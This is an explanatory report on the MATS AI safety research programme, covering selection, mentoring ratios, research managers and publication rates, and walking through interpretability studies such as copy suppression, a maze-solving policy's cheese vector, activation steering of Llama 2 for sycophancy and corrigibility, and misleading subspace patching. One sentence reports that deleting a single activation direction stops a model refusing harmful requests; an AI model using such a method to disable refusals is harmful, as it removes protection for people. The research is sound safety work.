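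Nanda's selection stayed separate, but 23 of his trainees also went through the central review, which allows a rough comparison. MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that 14 of the 23 failed the central filter. Eight of those 14 were still ranked by at least one stream as people it might take, about the same proportion as among the nine who passed. The two methods therefore pick different people, and the central filter would have rejected many who did well in Nanda's process before any mentor saw their work. The rankings don't show that other mentors saw something the central score had missed, because Nanda's own ranking may account for most of the eight.

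MATS's central process has since moved somewhat closer to Nanda's. Some streams in the summer 2026 round already used an optional test of research taste, or judgement about which questions and experiments are worthwhile. The test's rules on AI use were stricter than Nanda's, and MATS's *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* includes a "Cheated" label for applicants who misused AI tools. In its latest round, MATS has given applicants for experimental work one or two standard tests of research taste and technical skill before they apply to particular streams.

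Admission still depends partly on luck, even with central review. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes how an applicant with a background in automated planning and mathematics did poorly on several parts of the process for the round after summer 2026. Eight of the nine streams rejected the applicant, and the ninth made an offer.

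## How many scholars did one mentor supervise, and how much time did each get?

The number of scholars per mentor at MATS has fallen with almost every cohort since the programme began running at full scale. In summer 2022, MATS supported 31 scholars with seven mentors, or more than four scholars per mentor. For summer 2026, it announced 120 scholars and 100 mentors, or just over one scholar per mentor.

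| Cohort | Scholars | Mentors | Scholars per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | 4.4 |
| Winter 2022–23 | 58 | 17 | 3.4 |
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 15 | 4.0 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 or 23 | 3.2 or 2.7 |
| Summer 2024 | About 90 | 40 | 2.3 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 77 | 38 | 2.0 |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
| Winter 2026 | – | – | – |
| Summer 2026 | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |

The summer 2024 figures come from *Cody Rushing*, MATS's profile of an alumnus, and the summer 2025 figures come from MATS's *Summer 2025* page. For winter 2024–25, MATS gave the number of mentors in each research area, and these numbers add up to 38. MATS's *Winter 2026* page gives no totals.

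MATS said that 63 scholars worked with 20 mentors in winter 2023–24, but then named 23 mentors, seven returning and 16 new, without explaining the difference. It may have counted mentors who shared a stream as one, as it did in its statistics on stream sizes a year later.

Sharing scholars also makes the later ratios overstate how much mentoring each scholar got. In summer 2026, mentors from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere pooled their scholars in what MATS calls the "megastream". Each project has a primary mentor who makes the main decisions, and co-mentors attend its meetings as needed. Two scholars on a project with two mentors count as one scholar per mentor, even if the second mentor rarely attends meetings.

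### Large streams and small ones

The average also doesn't show how unevenly MATS divided its scholars among mentors. In winter 2023–24 Nanda supervised ten, probably about a third of the cohort's interpretability scholars. If there were 20 mentors, the other 19 supervised an average of 2.8 each. By 2026 Nanda had worked with about 60 scholars.

A typical scholar's stream is larger than the average stream, because more scholars are in the large ones. Suppose one mentor has ten scholars and nine mentors have one each. The average is 1.9 scholars per mentor, but more than half the scholars are in a stream of ten.

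The two measures can move in opposite directions. Between summer 2024 and winter 2024–25, the average number of scholars per mentor fell from 2.3 to 2.0, but the median scholar went from sharing a mentor with one other person to sharing with two, according to provisional figures from MATS. Fifteen mentors had two scholars each that winter, and streams of three to five had become more common. Interpretability had the most scholars per mentor of any research area, with 18 scholars for seven mentors, compared with eight for six in governance.

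### How MATS divided up the places

In its 2023 cohorts, MATS did not have enough money to give mentors all the scholars they wanted. Each mentor stated a maximum, and within those limits MATS's executive team gave places to the mentors it thought would make the best use of one more scholar. An experienced mentor might get four scholars before a less experienced one got any. But a new mentor's first scholar could be worth more than an experienced mentor's eighth, presumably because the eighth would get less attention and work on a less promising project. In winter 2023–24, most mentors received fewer scholars than their maximum, although two received more.

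At that stage MATS had few mentors to choose from. It had turned away only about two of the people who offered to mentor in summer 2023. For winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to mentor, and together they asked for 223 scholars when MATS expected to take 80.

MATS asked 12 advisers to rate these applicants out of ten and suggest how many scholars each should have. It generally accepted anyone with an average of seven or more, and added some with lower ratings to widen the range of research. It decided how many scholars to offer each mentor based on the advisers' suggestions and ratings and, for returning mentors, the opinions of former scholars and MATS staff. Some mentors took fewer scholars than MATS offered, which is partly why the cohort fell short of 80.

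A reader objected that nobody could check this process without knowing who the advisers were. MATS later named ten of them, including Nanda and Sharkey. It said that advisers had to declare conflicts of interest and that it ignored any ratings they gave themselves. Although the advisers included interpretability researchers, MATS accepted only seven of the 24 interpretability mentors who applied, the lowest proportion in any research area.

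### What a mentor can do in two hours a week

In its summer 2023 call, MATS told applicants to expect one to two hours a week with their mentor, plus messages on Slack. The following winter, the median scholar reported two hours of communication a week. The mean was three, so some scholars got much more. Two hours a week is 5% of a 40-hour week and adds up to 20 hours over a ten-week research phase.

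A mentor who meets each scholar alone for two hours a week needs four hours for two scholars. Ten scholars would take 20 hours, which is hard to combine with a full-time job. Nanda's scholars work in pairs, so he needs fewer meetings. In the format he announced in 2025, he meets each pair for an hour and a half a week, so four pairs take six hours, while meeting all eight scholars individually for the same length of time would take 12.

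Nanda thinks short meetings can be useful because research judgement, though slow to learn, takes little time to apply. Suppose a pair of scholars finds that GPT-2 Small stops naming the right person when they delete a certain attention head. They conclude that the head keeps track of names. An experienced mentor may see at once that the head could be tracking any repeated word, and suggest a test sentence that would distinguish the two explanations. This takes the mentor a minute, and the pair may then spend days on the experiment. A mentor can also help them choose a problem, point them to a paper they have missed, or tell them to give up on an idea.

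Scholars have to do the programming and make most daily decisions themselves. Nanda's past scholars told him that he was good at finding flaws and coming up with ideas, but expected people to work independently and could be blunt.

Other mentors offer similar amounts of time. Arthur Conmy, a former scholar of Nanda's who now works for him at Google DeepMind, has his own stream. He holds a one-hour group meeting each week and fairly often adds extra ones to deal with problems. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit developing a theoretical approach to explaining how neural networks behave, offers each scholar at least an hour a week with a mentor and says two or three hours is not uncommon.

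In summer 2023, about half the scholars said their mentor discussed only the broad outline of their project, and the rest said their mentor also got involved in the details. MATS found no correlation between whether mentors got involved in the details and how much time they spent.

Scholars get much of their other help from one another. In a MATS alumni survey, 82% said their peers were the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, and 72% said the same of mentorship. After summer 2023, MATS noted that mentors only sometimes helped scholars with practical problems such as debugging code or learning tools like TransformerLens, and that its own staff did not explicitly cover these either.

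### Why MATS introduced research managers

MATS first offered coaching by its own staff in winter 2022–23. Scholars could ask for sessions on planning their research, working productively or choosing a career, and the coaches kept these conversations confidential from mentors. According to MATS, 49 of the 60 scholars used the service in summer 2023, for an average of 3.4 hours each over the whole programme. However, the coaches did not usually meet mentors, and two scholars in the same stream could have different coaches, so if both were stuck for the same reason, it might go unnoticed.

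That autumn, MATS tried having a staff member, now called a research manager, meet weekly with each scholar supervised by Ethan Perez, who works at Anthropic. The manager asked how the project was going, what was holding it up, whether the scholar needed more computing power and whether they had any feedback for Perez, then sent Perez a summary. Perez said these notes gave him almost all the value of his own one-to-one check-ins and wished the arrangement had started sooner. MATS switched to research managers for most streams that winter.

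Scholars can tell a research manager about difficulties they have reason to hide from a mentor, because mentors influence who gets a place in the extension phase. That winter, one mentor replaced group meetings with individual ones after scholars passed on feedback through their research manager.

The managers' effect on the quality of the research is much harder to measure. The median scholar in winter 2023–24 estimated that they had accomplished 10% more because of research management, and the median mentor said the same about their own work. Both figures were guesses made at the end of the programme, and MATS had no comparison group without managers.

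The estimates also fit poorly with the answers to a second question, which MATS considered much the same as the first. The median scholar reported gaining ten extra productive hours over ten weeks, or 2.5% for someone working 40 hours a week. Part of the gap may be real, since advice to abandon a bad experiment can improve the results without adding hours. But the answers to two similar questions differ by a factor of four, so neither is a good measure of the effect.

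MATS also asked mentors whether they would have spent the extra time with scholars themselves if there had been no managers, and 57% of those who answered said "probably not". The managers may therefore have given scholars support they would otherwise have lacked in about half of these streams, and saved the mentor some work in the others. Among mentors with a manager, 40% wanted someone with more research experience.

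One reader of MATS's report thought scholars should learn to write the weekly summaries themselves, because keeping a supervisor informed is an important research skill. A MATS staff member agreed that the skill was important but was reluctant to spend much time on it during a ten-week project. That seems reasonable, though scholars will have no research manager in most of their later jobs.

### When mentors had too little time

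Scholars in winter 2023–24 rated their mentors 8.1 out of 10 on average, but a few had little contact with them. One scholar's remote mentor met them once a week for 20 to 30 minutes in the last two or three weeks, mostly to hear updates. The mentor gave emotional support and introduced them to other people, but offered almost no help over Slack with the project. Another scholar's mentor knew the project only in outline. That scholar liked the freedom but would have preferred more involvement, and relied on a fellow scholar and a research manager for guidance.

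A later MATS survey of alumni from several cohorts found that the mentors who provided less value generally had very limited time or less mentoring experience. Large streams were not necessarily worse, since a mentor with one scholar and a demanding job may be harder to reach than one with eight scholars who sets aside most of a day for them each week. Ratings by stream size would help to settle this, but MATS did not include them in its reports.

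In winter 2023–24, 74% of mentors said mentoring had taken time from their projects outside MATS. One in five said that taking another scholar would have left less time for the scholars they already had. Far fewer mentors found that MATS had advanced their own research agenda than had expected it to. MATS thought this was mainly because first-time mentors had expected too much from a ten-week programme.

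For some mentors, the main benefit was practice at mentoring. One planned to take two or three interns the following summer, but without MATS might have felt confident taking only one or two. They estimated that the programme had put them three to six months ahead as a mentor, and considered this more important than the research their scholars produced. So some of the time mentors spent probably increased the supervision available later.

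### Three cohorts a year and a residency

The number of people willing to mentor kept growing, and 115 applied to mentor in summer 2025. MATS responded by running more and larger cohorts. It moved to three fellowships a year, holding its first autumn cohort from 28 September to 4 December 2026, and added tracks for biosecurity and for people founding organisations. It had announced both changes that spring.

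With more cohorts, mentors are more likely to supervise several groups of scholars at once. The ratios in the table leave out scholars in the extension phase, who still have mentors but meet them less often. MATS reported that 75 of the 98 scholars from summer 2025 were staying for another six months. A mentor who takes new scholars in every cohort could easily still be advising people from the previous two.

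In August 2026, MATS opened applications for the MATS Residency, which should need less supervision because residents will direct their own research, with help from MATS staff. It will take up to 30 experienced researchers a year, for 6 to 24 months, starting in early 2027. One track is for established researchers moving into AI safety from other fields, another offers a two-year staff post as an alternative to a PhD or postdoc, and the third is for people starting a new research agenda or organisation. Newcomers without a substantial body of work still have to apply for the ordinary fellowship and find a mentor with a place for them.

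## What did a typical project look like, and how often did it end in a paper?

A scholar's project had to be small enough for one or two people to make real progress in eight to ten weeks, with a couple of hours of mentoring a week. Interpretability projects commonly took one of four forms, and many combined two or more.

Some scholars picked one behaviour of a small model and worked out how the model produces it. Nanda's list of open problems, for example, suggested studying acronyms. GPT-2 Small is fairly good at continuing "The Acrobatic Circus Group (ACG) and the Ringmaster Friendship Union (" with "RFU". A scholar would vary the sentence to see what breaks the behaviour, use patching to find the heads responsible, guess at the algorithm and try to prove the guess wrong.

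Other scholars tested or improved a method, such as sparse autoencoders, or built a tool or benchmark for other researchers. One mentor in winter 2023–24 told MATS that the biggest result of mentoring was an interpretability benchmarking project that would not otherwise have happened. Others used a model's internals to work on a safety problem. Some of Nanda's scholars, for instance, showed that deleting one direction from a model's activations stops it refusing harmful requests.

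A scholar can tell fairly easily whether a tool works, or whether a safety application beats a simpler method. But an explanation of a behaviour can always be incomplete, so the scholar has to decide how to measure what is missing and how much of it matters.

### From sprint to paper

The winter 2023–24 cohort followed this timetable, with the first stage only for Nanda's stream:

| Stage | Dates | What scholars produced |
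|---|---|---|
| Research sprint | Last two weeks of training, ending 22 December | First results, in pairs |
| Research phase | 8 January to 15 March | A written plan halfway through and a ten-minute talk at the end |
| Extension phase | April to late July | A paper, forum post or codebase |

Ten MATS alumni graded the written plans out of 100 points: 20 for describing a risk from AI, 40 for explaining how the research would reduce it, and 40 for the planned work. The median score was 76. Many scholars reused the text in grant applications to the Long-Term Future Fund, which paid for much of the extension phase. Of the 42 who applied, 30 got a grant.

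The talk was marked out of 100, with 50 points for explaining what the scholar had done, 30 for explaining why, and 20 for style. The audience graded generously, and a typical score was 86. Neither the plan nor the talk tested whether the results were correct, though the talk gave other researchers a chance to object. One former scholar complained in MATS's 2024 alumni survey that the plan and the talk had taken quite a bit of time away from research. Some mentors in summer 2023 seem to have agreed, because they told their scholars to put less effort into the plan.

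Few projects were ready to publish by the time of the talk. Scholars who stayed for the spring 2024 extension told MATS that they had only started to build momentum in the first ten weeks and were far from having results strong enough to publish. They often planned around conference deadlines. That year, submissions to NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, were due on 22 May, and those to a workshop on mechanistic interpretability were due a week later. A pair who began in the December sprint and submitted to NeurIPS had therefore spent more than five months on the project. Those who wanted to publish sooner could post on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, where much AI safety research first appears, without waiting for reviewers.

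### Copy suppression, a project from summer 2023

In the indirect object study that ARENA teaches, two attention heads in GPT-2 Small, 10.7 and 11.10, lower the score of the right name, and nobody knew why a model would learn to do that. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) found that head 10.7 does much the same thing in ordinary text, where it is usually helpful.

Their example is the phrase "All's fair in love and war". Words that have appeared in a text often appear again, so after "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love". Head 10.7 attends back to the first "love" and lowers that word's score, which leaves "war" as the model's top prediction. If a researcher removes the head, the model predicts "love and love".

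The researchers called this copy suppression. When earlier components predict a word that is already in the text, the head attends to the earlier occurrence and reduces that word's score. In two-name sentences, the name movers copy the right answer, so the head reduces the right answer's score, but not by enough to change the model's top choice.

Callum McDougall, Arthur Conmy and Cody Rushing did the work in the summer 2023 cohort, with Nanda as main supervisor and Thomas McGrath as a second adviser. The paper's acknowledgements credit MATS with funding and mentorship. MATS's page for the paper lists only McDougall and Rushing as fellows, but all three present it as work done in the programme in their accompanying post, *All's Fair in Love and Love*.

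### How they tested the explanation

The researchers first looked for the places where head 10.7 matters. They ran the model on a large sample of web pages similar to its training data and used mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average over many texts, to find the 5% of predictions that the head affected most. In 80% of the cases they sampled, all three steps were present: a word from earlier in the text was among the model's ten most likely predictions, was one of the two words the head attended to most, and was one of the ten words whose scores the head lowered most.

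This could still have been a coincidence of the texts they sampled, so they also used the head's weights (its learned numbers) to calculate what it would do for each word in the model's vocabulary. For 85% of the vocabulary, if the head attends to a word, that word is among the ten it would suppress most. For 96%, if the model is about to predict a word, the head attends to that word more than to any other, at least in a simplified setting where each position holds information about only one word.

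Neither calculation shows how much of the head's work is copy suppression. To measure this, the researchers designed an ablation that removes everything else the head does:

1. At each position, keep the head's output only from the 5% of earlier words that the model is predicting most strongly. Replace the rest with averages. After "All's fair in love and", this keeps what the head takes from "love".
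2. From what remains, keep only the part that lowers the score of the word the head is attending to.
3. Compare the model's predictions with its normal ones, using KL divergence, a measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities that is zero when they are identical.
4. Do the same with the head's direct effect on the predictions removed entirely.

The share of the effect explained is 1 − D₁/D₂, where D₁ is the average shift in the predictions when only copy suppression is kept and D₂ is the average shift when the direct effect is removed. For example, if D₁ were 0.023 and D₂ were 0.100, the share would be 77%. The actual result was 76.9%. Limiting which words the head could draw on removed only about 5% of the effect when the researchers tried it alone, but limiting what the head could write removed about 19%, so the explanation was less accurate about what the head writes than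 about which words it draws on.

The test covers only the head's direct effect on the final prediction. The researchers checked that this was reasonable by ablating the head's separate paths through the model, and found that most of its effect on accuracy came through the direct path.

The researchers arrived at the final ablation by trial and error. They repeatedly ran a draft on web text, looked for apparent cases of copy suppression that it had missed, and adjusted it. This taught them that the head also suppresses close variants of a word, such as its plural or capitalised form. Adjusting a test until it captures what researchers are looking for may make their explanation look somewhat better than it is, but this test has few adjustable parts and still left 23% unexplained.

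They also found a gap in their account of what determines where the head attends. For a long time they believed, and all their experiments supported, that it relied mainly on the direction in the activations that represents the predicted word. But when they gave the head only that direction, it performed much worse, so it must also use other information, which they could not identify. The paper also does not explain when the head acts strongly or weakly, or why the model learned such a head. They found signs of copy suppression in several other models, but no other head that was as clear an example of it as head 10.7.

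### What the head has to do with self-repair

When a researcher deletes an important component, later components often compensate, which is called self-repair. The backup name movers described earlier are one example. Copy suppression causes self-repair in a different way. Once the copying stops, a head that suppresses copying has nothing to suppress.

Suppose the name movers raise the score of "Mary" by 5 and heads 10.7 and 11.10 lower it by 2, for a net gain of 3. Without the name movers, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so the two heads stop lowering its score, which ends up close to 0 instead of −2. Because the score drops by only about 3, a researcher who didn't know about the two heads would underestimate the name movers' effect.

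Rushing deleted the name movers and measured the change in each later head's contribution to the difference between the two names' scores. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 accounted for 39% of the total compensation. This figure applies to one kind of sentence in one model.

Much of the rest came from the backup name movers. The researchers expected these heads to respond to the direction that represents the name, too. To test this, they patched the change caused by the deletion into the later heads' inputs but left out that direction. Most of the backup heads behaved almost as before, so something else must trigger them.

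The finding matters for interpretability methods that delete components one at a time to see which are important, because these methods can underrate a head that others compensate for. A search for the heads that help with a task may also miss those that work against it. Later research has used the result to study how models choose between a learned fact and a false statement in the prompt. Campregher and colleagues found in *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?* that the heads that favour the fact do so by suppressing copying in general, so strengthening them can also suppress correct facts.

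### Why the question fitted a summer

The project was about one of the 144 attention heads in a model small enough to run in a free online notebook. Earlier researchers had found the head, shown that it behaved oddly and published the sentences that triggered this behaviour. With TransformerLens, the team could test an idea on a sentence like "All's fair in love and war" in minutes, and only needed larger samples once the idea looked promising.

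Nanda's list also included the question of what the negative heads do outside two-name sentences, which he graded C, meaning enough work for an internship. That estimate was about right, as the programme's main phase that summer lasted eight weeks and the paper came out in October, about five weeks after that phase ended.

McDougall had already founded ARENA and written its exercise on the indirect object study, and Conmy had co-authored that study, so it would be misleading to call the copy suppression project a beginners' project. Rushing noticed copy suppression independently while working on self-repair.

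Even this group lost a lot of time. They were most productive in the first two weeks of the programme, when they ran experiments without thinking about a paper, and they never quite returned to that pace. Rushing spent almost two weeks, about a quarter of an eight-week programme, on complicated ablations meant to support one hypothesis about self-repair that the results kept failing to confirm. Rushing suggested comparing notes with a mentor to learn when to give up.

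### How often scholars published

MATS and Nanda have both published figures on this, which look similar but measure different things.

| Figure | Who it covers | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 68% | 72 alumni of the first four cohorts, surveyed in 2024 | Any alignment research published during or since MATS |
| 75% | Scholars in the spring 2024 extension | A paper, forum post or codebase |
| 43% or 57% | The same scholars | A conference or other peer-reviewed paper |
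| Over 30 papers | Nanda's MATS scholars, up to August 2025 | Papers, many of them still under review |

In the alumni survey, 45% of respondents had written a LessWrong post, the most common kind of publication. Only 46% of the alumni MATS contacted took part, and those who had published may have been more likely to answer. Some respondents had finished MATS more than two years earlier, so their publications could have come from later work.

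The extension figures cover a much shorter period, but also a more select group. Scholars needed their mentor's endorsement and usually outside funding to get in, and they stayed because they wanted to finish their research. MATS gives two versions of the conference figure. In its summary, it says 57% of those who published had a conference paper accepted, which would be 43% of all the scholars in the extension, but later it says about 57% of the whole group published a peer-reviewed paper. The follow-up survey reached only 18 of the 36 scholars, so a few people could change either figure a lot.

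The 36 extension scholars came from the winter 2023–24 cohort of 63. If the 18 were typical, between 15 and 21 of the 36 had a peer-reviewed paper by the end of 2024. That is roughly a quarter to a third of the cohort, plus any scholars who published without taking the extension. Halfway through the main programme, mentors had thought that 77% of the scholars they assessed could write a first-author paper for a top conference within a year if they wanted to. The mentors were probably optimistic, though the two figures aren't directly comparable because some scholars will have preferred to do something else.

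In August 2025, Nanda said he had supervised over 30 MATS papers and 15 papers at top conferences, and had mentored 50 junior researchers. These figures don't give a publication rate, because his scholars work in pairs, some write several papers, and he also helps trainees who never reach the research phase. In different parts of his announcement, he wrote that the "typical" recent scholar, "almost all" of them and "all" of them had published as joint first author at a major conference. He was advertising for applicants, but even the weakest of these claims is well above the estimate for MATS as a whole. His scholars had also passed two rounds of selection based on research, and worked in a subject where experiments are quick.

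A count of acceptances also combines papers held to quite different standards. For example, *Copy Suppression* is listed in the NeurIPS 2023 programme, which also includes workshop papers, and these usually face a lighter review than main-conference papers.

### What short projects encourage

A ten-week limit has advantages for a newcomer. Scholars find out quickly whether an idea works, and they leave with something an employer or grant-maker can read. They also go through the whole process once, from choosing an experiment to defending the result, which they might not do in the first year of a longer project.

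The same limit favours questions that someone has already made precise. In summer 2023, a third of MATS's final projects involved evaluations or demonstrations, and a fifth involved mechanistic interpretability. A reader of MATS's report worried that the programme was focusing too much on work with clear feedback and easily shown results, and would have preferred perhaps half those shares, with more speculative and neglected research instead. MATS replied that projects which often "touch reality" tended to have the highest expected value, and pointed out that it had also supported several neglected lines of research, including steering vectors when they were new.

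A fifth of the projects doesn't seem excessive for a subject with that many willing mentors. The reader's concern applies better to which questions scholars choose within interpretability. In a summer, a scholar can explain most of what one attention head does. Finding out whether such explanations would help anyone detect a dangerous model takes much longer, and the scholar might have nothing to present in March.

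Another reader asked MATS to name its most valuable research and most promising scholars, because a donor would care more about those than about satisfaction ratings. MATS answered that it expected most of its impact to come from scholars' later careers, and that it often valued their research mainly as training. Training scholars and producing results sometimes conflict. Some mentors played down results and encouraged scholars to change direction often, to improve the scholars' judgement about what to work on.

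The reader agreed that training probably mattered more, but argued that it takes years to measure, and that good original research during the programme is a strong sign of future ability. They also acknowledged that a scholar may produce excellent work because the mentor handed over a ready-made project. That seems right, and it limits what anyone can infer from a publication rate. *Copy Suppression* is good evidence that its lead authors could design a hard test and report where their explanation failed it, but weaker evidence that they could find a question worth a summer's work, since a version of this one was already on their mentor's list.

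By the following winter, scholars seemed to be aiming more deliberately at papers. The share who saw their publication record as an obstacle to a safety career had risen during the summer 2023 programme but fell during the winter one. MATS thought the share fell because scholars were choosing publishable projects and changing direction less. Over 60% still named their publication record as an obstacle at the end of the winter programme, more than named any other, so a scholar whose mentor encouraged frequent changes of direction risked weakening their next job application.

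## Which findings about circuits and internal directions came from scholars?

The copy suppression project explained what one attention head does. Other scholars looked for directions, which are combinations of the numbers in an activation that track some property, such as how positive a text is. If a model represents sentiment this way, a researcher can read it by measuring how far an activation lies along the direction. All five papers below credit MATS in their acknowledgements or author notes. Three came from Nanda's stream and two from the streams of Turner and Hubinger.

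### A goal inside a maze-solving network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked for a network's goal in its activations. A team that included Sharkey had trained the 3.5-million-parameter network to find cheese in a maze. During training the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese is somewhere else, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the corner. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system remains competent but pursues a goal its trainers did not intend.

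The researchers first tried to predict which way the network would go at the fork where the two routes divide. Using three distances, such as the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, they predicted correctly in 82.4% of mazes, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The choice therefore depends partly on the layout of the maze.

About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that roughly matches the map of the maze. The researchers picked out the 11 cheese-tracking channels by looking at plots of these grids. To check their choice, they replaced the activations in these 11 channels with those from a different maze. The network's most likely move at the fork changed 40% of the time when the cheese was somewhere else in the second maze, and 11% of the time when it was in the same place. The channels therefore carry mostly the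 cheese's location, along with a little other information.

The team then set a single activation, out of 32,768, to a high value at a chosen spot, and the network often went there. This worked less well for squares far from the usual route to the corner. Moving the real cheese worked better than editing all 11 channels, so other parts of the network must track the cheese too.

They also computed a "cheese vector" by running the network on the same maze with and without cheese and subtracting one set of activations from the other. Subtracting this vector during a run made the network largely ignore the cheese, but adding it had no effect. A similar vector for the corner worked only when they added it.

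Researchers still study goal misgeneralisation in mazes. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a maze with cheese in the corner, and the agents in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) look for coloured shapes. Subtracting activations has become much more common in work on language models. Turner, Ulisse Mini and Monte MacDiarmid, who worked on the maze paper, also co-wrote the paper on steering a model with "Love" minus "Hate".

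### Steering Llama 2 with an average difference

A vector made from one pair of prompts captures everything that differs between them, including things the researcher doesn't care about. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) reduced this noise by averaging over hundreds of pairs. The paper won an outstanding paper award at ACL 2024, a leading conference on language processing.

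Each pair consists of one multiple-choice question with two different answers filled in. For sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, one prompt ends with the letter of the sycophantic answer and the other with the letter of the alternative. The researchers record the activation at that letter in one layer of the model. With n questions, the steering vector is

v = (1/n) × the sum of (activation for the sycophantic answer − activation for the other answer).

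Suppose an activation had only three numbers instead of thousands, and there were two questions:

| | Sycophantic answer | Other answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | A: (4, 1, 7) | B: (1, −1, 7) | (3, 2, 0) |
| Question 2 | B: (3, −1, 2) | A: (2, 1, 2) | (1, −2, 0) |
| Average | | | (2, 0, 0) |

In this example, the third number depends on the question's topic, so it cancels within each pair. The second depends on whether the answer is A or B, and it cancels in the average because the sycophantic answer is A once and B once. That leaves the first number, which depends on sycophancy. A researcher can make the model more sycophantic by adding the vector to its activations at every position after the user's prompt, which changes (1, 0, 5) to (3, 0, 5). Subtracting the vector instead gives (−1, 0, 5).

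Panickssery and colleagues tested seven behaviours in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2, Meta's open model. One was corrigibility, here the willingness to let developers change the model. On 50 new questions, the larger model gave the corrigible answer an average probability of 0.57. Adding the corrigibility vector raised this probability to 0.83, and subtracting the vector lowered it to 0.45. The vector for hallucination, or making things up, had a similar effect. But adding the sycophancy vector slightly reduced the probability of a sycophantic answer, from 0.63 to 0.60.

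Steering often added to the effect of written instructions, and scores on a general knowledge test changed by only a few points. Computing a vector took less than five minutes on one graphics processor. However, stronger steering made the model's writing worse, which limited how much steering the researchers could use.

Researchers still use the method, and *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), for example, makes its vectors from average differences. But they now trust steering less. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes how later work reduced the early optimism, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), a thesis about this method, cites small average effects and low reliability on several datasets. Both try to predict from the activations whether a vector will work, which a developer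 would need to know before relying on one.

### A direction for sentiment

A steering vector can change a model's behaviour even if the model does not normally use the vector's direction. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) investigated whether models have a direction for sentiment and whether they use it.

The researchers filled in a template for short film reviews with either positive or negative words, then used five methods to find a direction that separated the positive adjectives from the negative ones. In the first layer of GPT-2 Small, two of the methods, the average difference and a simple classifier, found almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 (1 means identical and 0 unrelated). Even the least similar pair of directions from the five methods had a similarity of 0.73, while a random direction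 scored at most about 0.02 against any of them.

To test whether a model uses the sentiment direction, the researchers had Pythia-2.8b, an open model, classify real film reviews as positive or negative. They kept only reviews that contained a comma and that the model classified correctly, so its accuracy started at 100%. Deleting the direction at every word and layer reduced accuracy to 62%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model lost 76% of its advantage over chance. Deleting random directions changed the results by less than 1%.

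Deleting the direction only at commas caused an 18-point drop, nearly half the total, although a comma has no sentiment of its own. Curt Tigges, one of the lead authors, had discovered that the model collects information about a phrase at the punctuation after it and reads it later, which the paper calls summarisation. The team also tested this on short stories in which one character loves parties and another hates them. Changing what the model read from the commas reduced the difference between the two possible answers by 37%, about as much as changing what it read from the phrases before them.

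Summarisation also mattered more over longer distances. In a version with full stops, changing the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of changing the phrases. When the researchers inserted 22 tokens (words or parts of words) of irrelevant text, this ratio rose to 1.15.

Tigges and colleagues mostly left out the layers between the attention layers, and they suspected that their direction might combine several more specific ones. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) follows up on that possibility. It also looks for a shared sentiment direction, then examines how the representation varies with the way a text expresses sentiment. The 2023 direction now seems like a good first approximation.

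### How a patch can activate a dormant direction

One of the five methods in the sentiment study was distributed alignment search. Researchers copy an activation's position along a direction from one run of the model into another, and adjust the direction until the copying changes the model's answer as much as possible. In Pythia-1.4b, a direction found this way scored 109.8% on a scale where copying the whole activation scores 100%. This is odd because copying part of an activation had a larger effect than copying all of it, and Tigges and colleagues warned that the method might produce activations the model never normally has.

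In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed how such a patch can mislead. Their simplest example is a network that takes a number x and computes three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x). Its output is twice the second number plus the third, so it always equals x. The third number carries x to the output. The first changes with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, meaning it is always zero but would affect the output if it were not.

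Now suppose a researcher patches from a run on the input 5 into a run on the input 3, along a direction that combines the first two hidden numbers equally:

1. The run on 3 has the hidden numbers (3, 0, 3), and the run on 5 has (5, 0, 5).
2. The two runs lie at different points along the direction, but only because their first numbers differ.
3. To match the second run along this direction, the patch raises both the first and second numbers by 1. The hidden numbers are now (4, 1, 3).
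4. The output is 2 × 1 + 3 = 5, as if the input had been 5.

The third number, which normally carries the signal, stayed at 3 throughout. Patching only the first number would not change the output, because it is disconnected. Patching only the second would not either, because it is zero in both runs. Patching along the direction that combines them does change the output, so a researcher could easily conclude that the network uses this direction to carry its input.

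The same thing happened in GPT-2 Small on the two-name sentences from the indirect object study. The name movers rely on earlier heads for information about whether the repeated name came first or second. A layer between the two groups has no attention heads and contributes little to the task. Distributed alignment search still found a direction there that seemed to carry the names' order. The researchers compared it with a direction in the residual stream, through which the information does pass. The table shows how much patching along each direction reduced the model's preference for the right name.

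| What the researchers patched | Layer that contributes little | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

A figure of 100% means the preference has disappeared, and a negative figure means it has grown. In the layer that contributes little, most of the effect depended on dimensions that cannot influence the output by themselves. The layer has at least 2,304 of these, because it computes 3,072 numbers internally and passes on only 768.

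Makelov and colleagues also found misleading directions for facts in the larger GPT-2 XL. Patching along one of these directions can make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, even in a layer where patching the whole activation has almost no effect. They showed that a well-known method of editing facts in a model's weights does nearly the same thing as this patching in many layers. This explains an earlier finding that the edits can succeed in layers that do not seem to store the fact.

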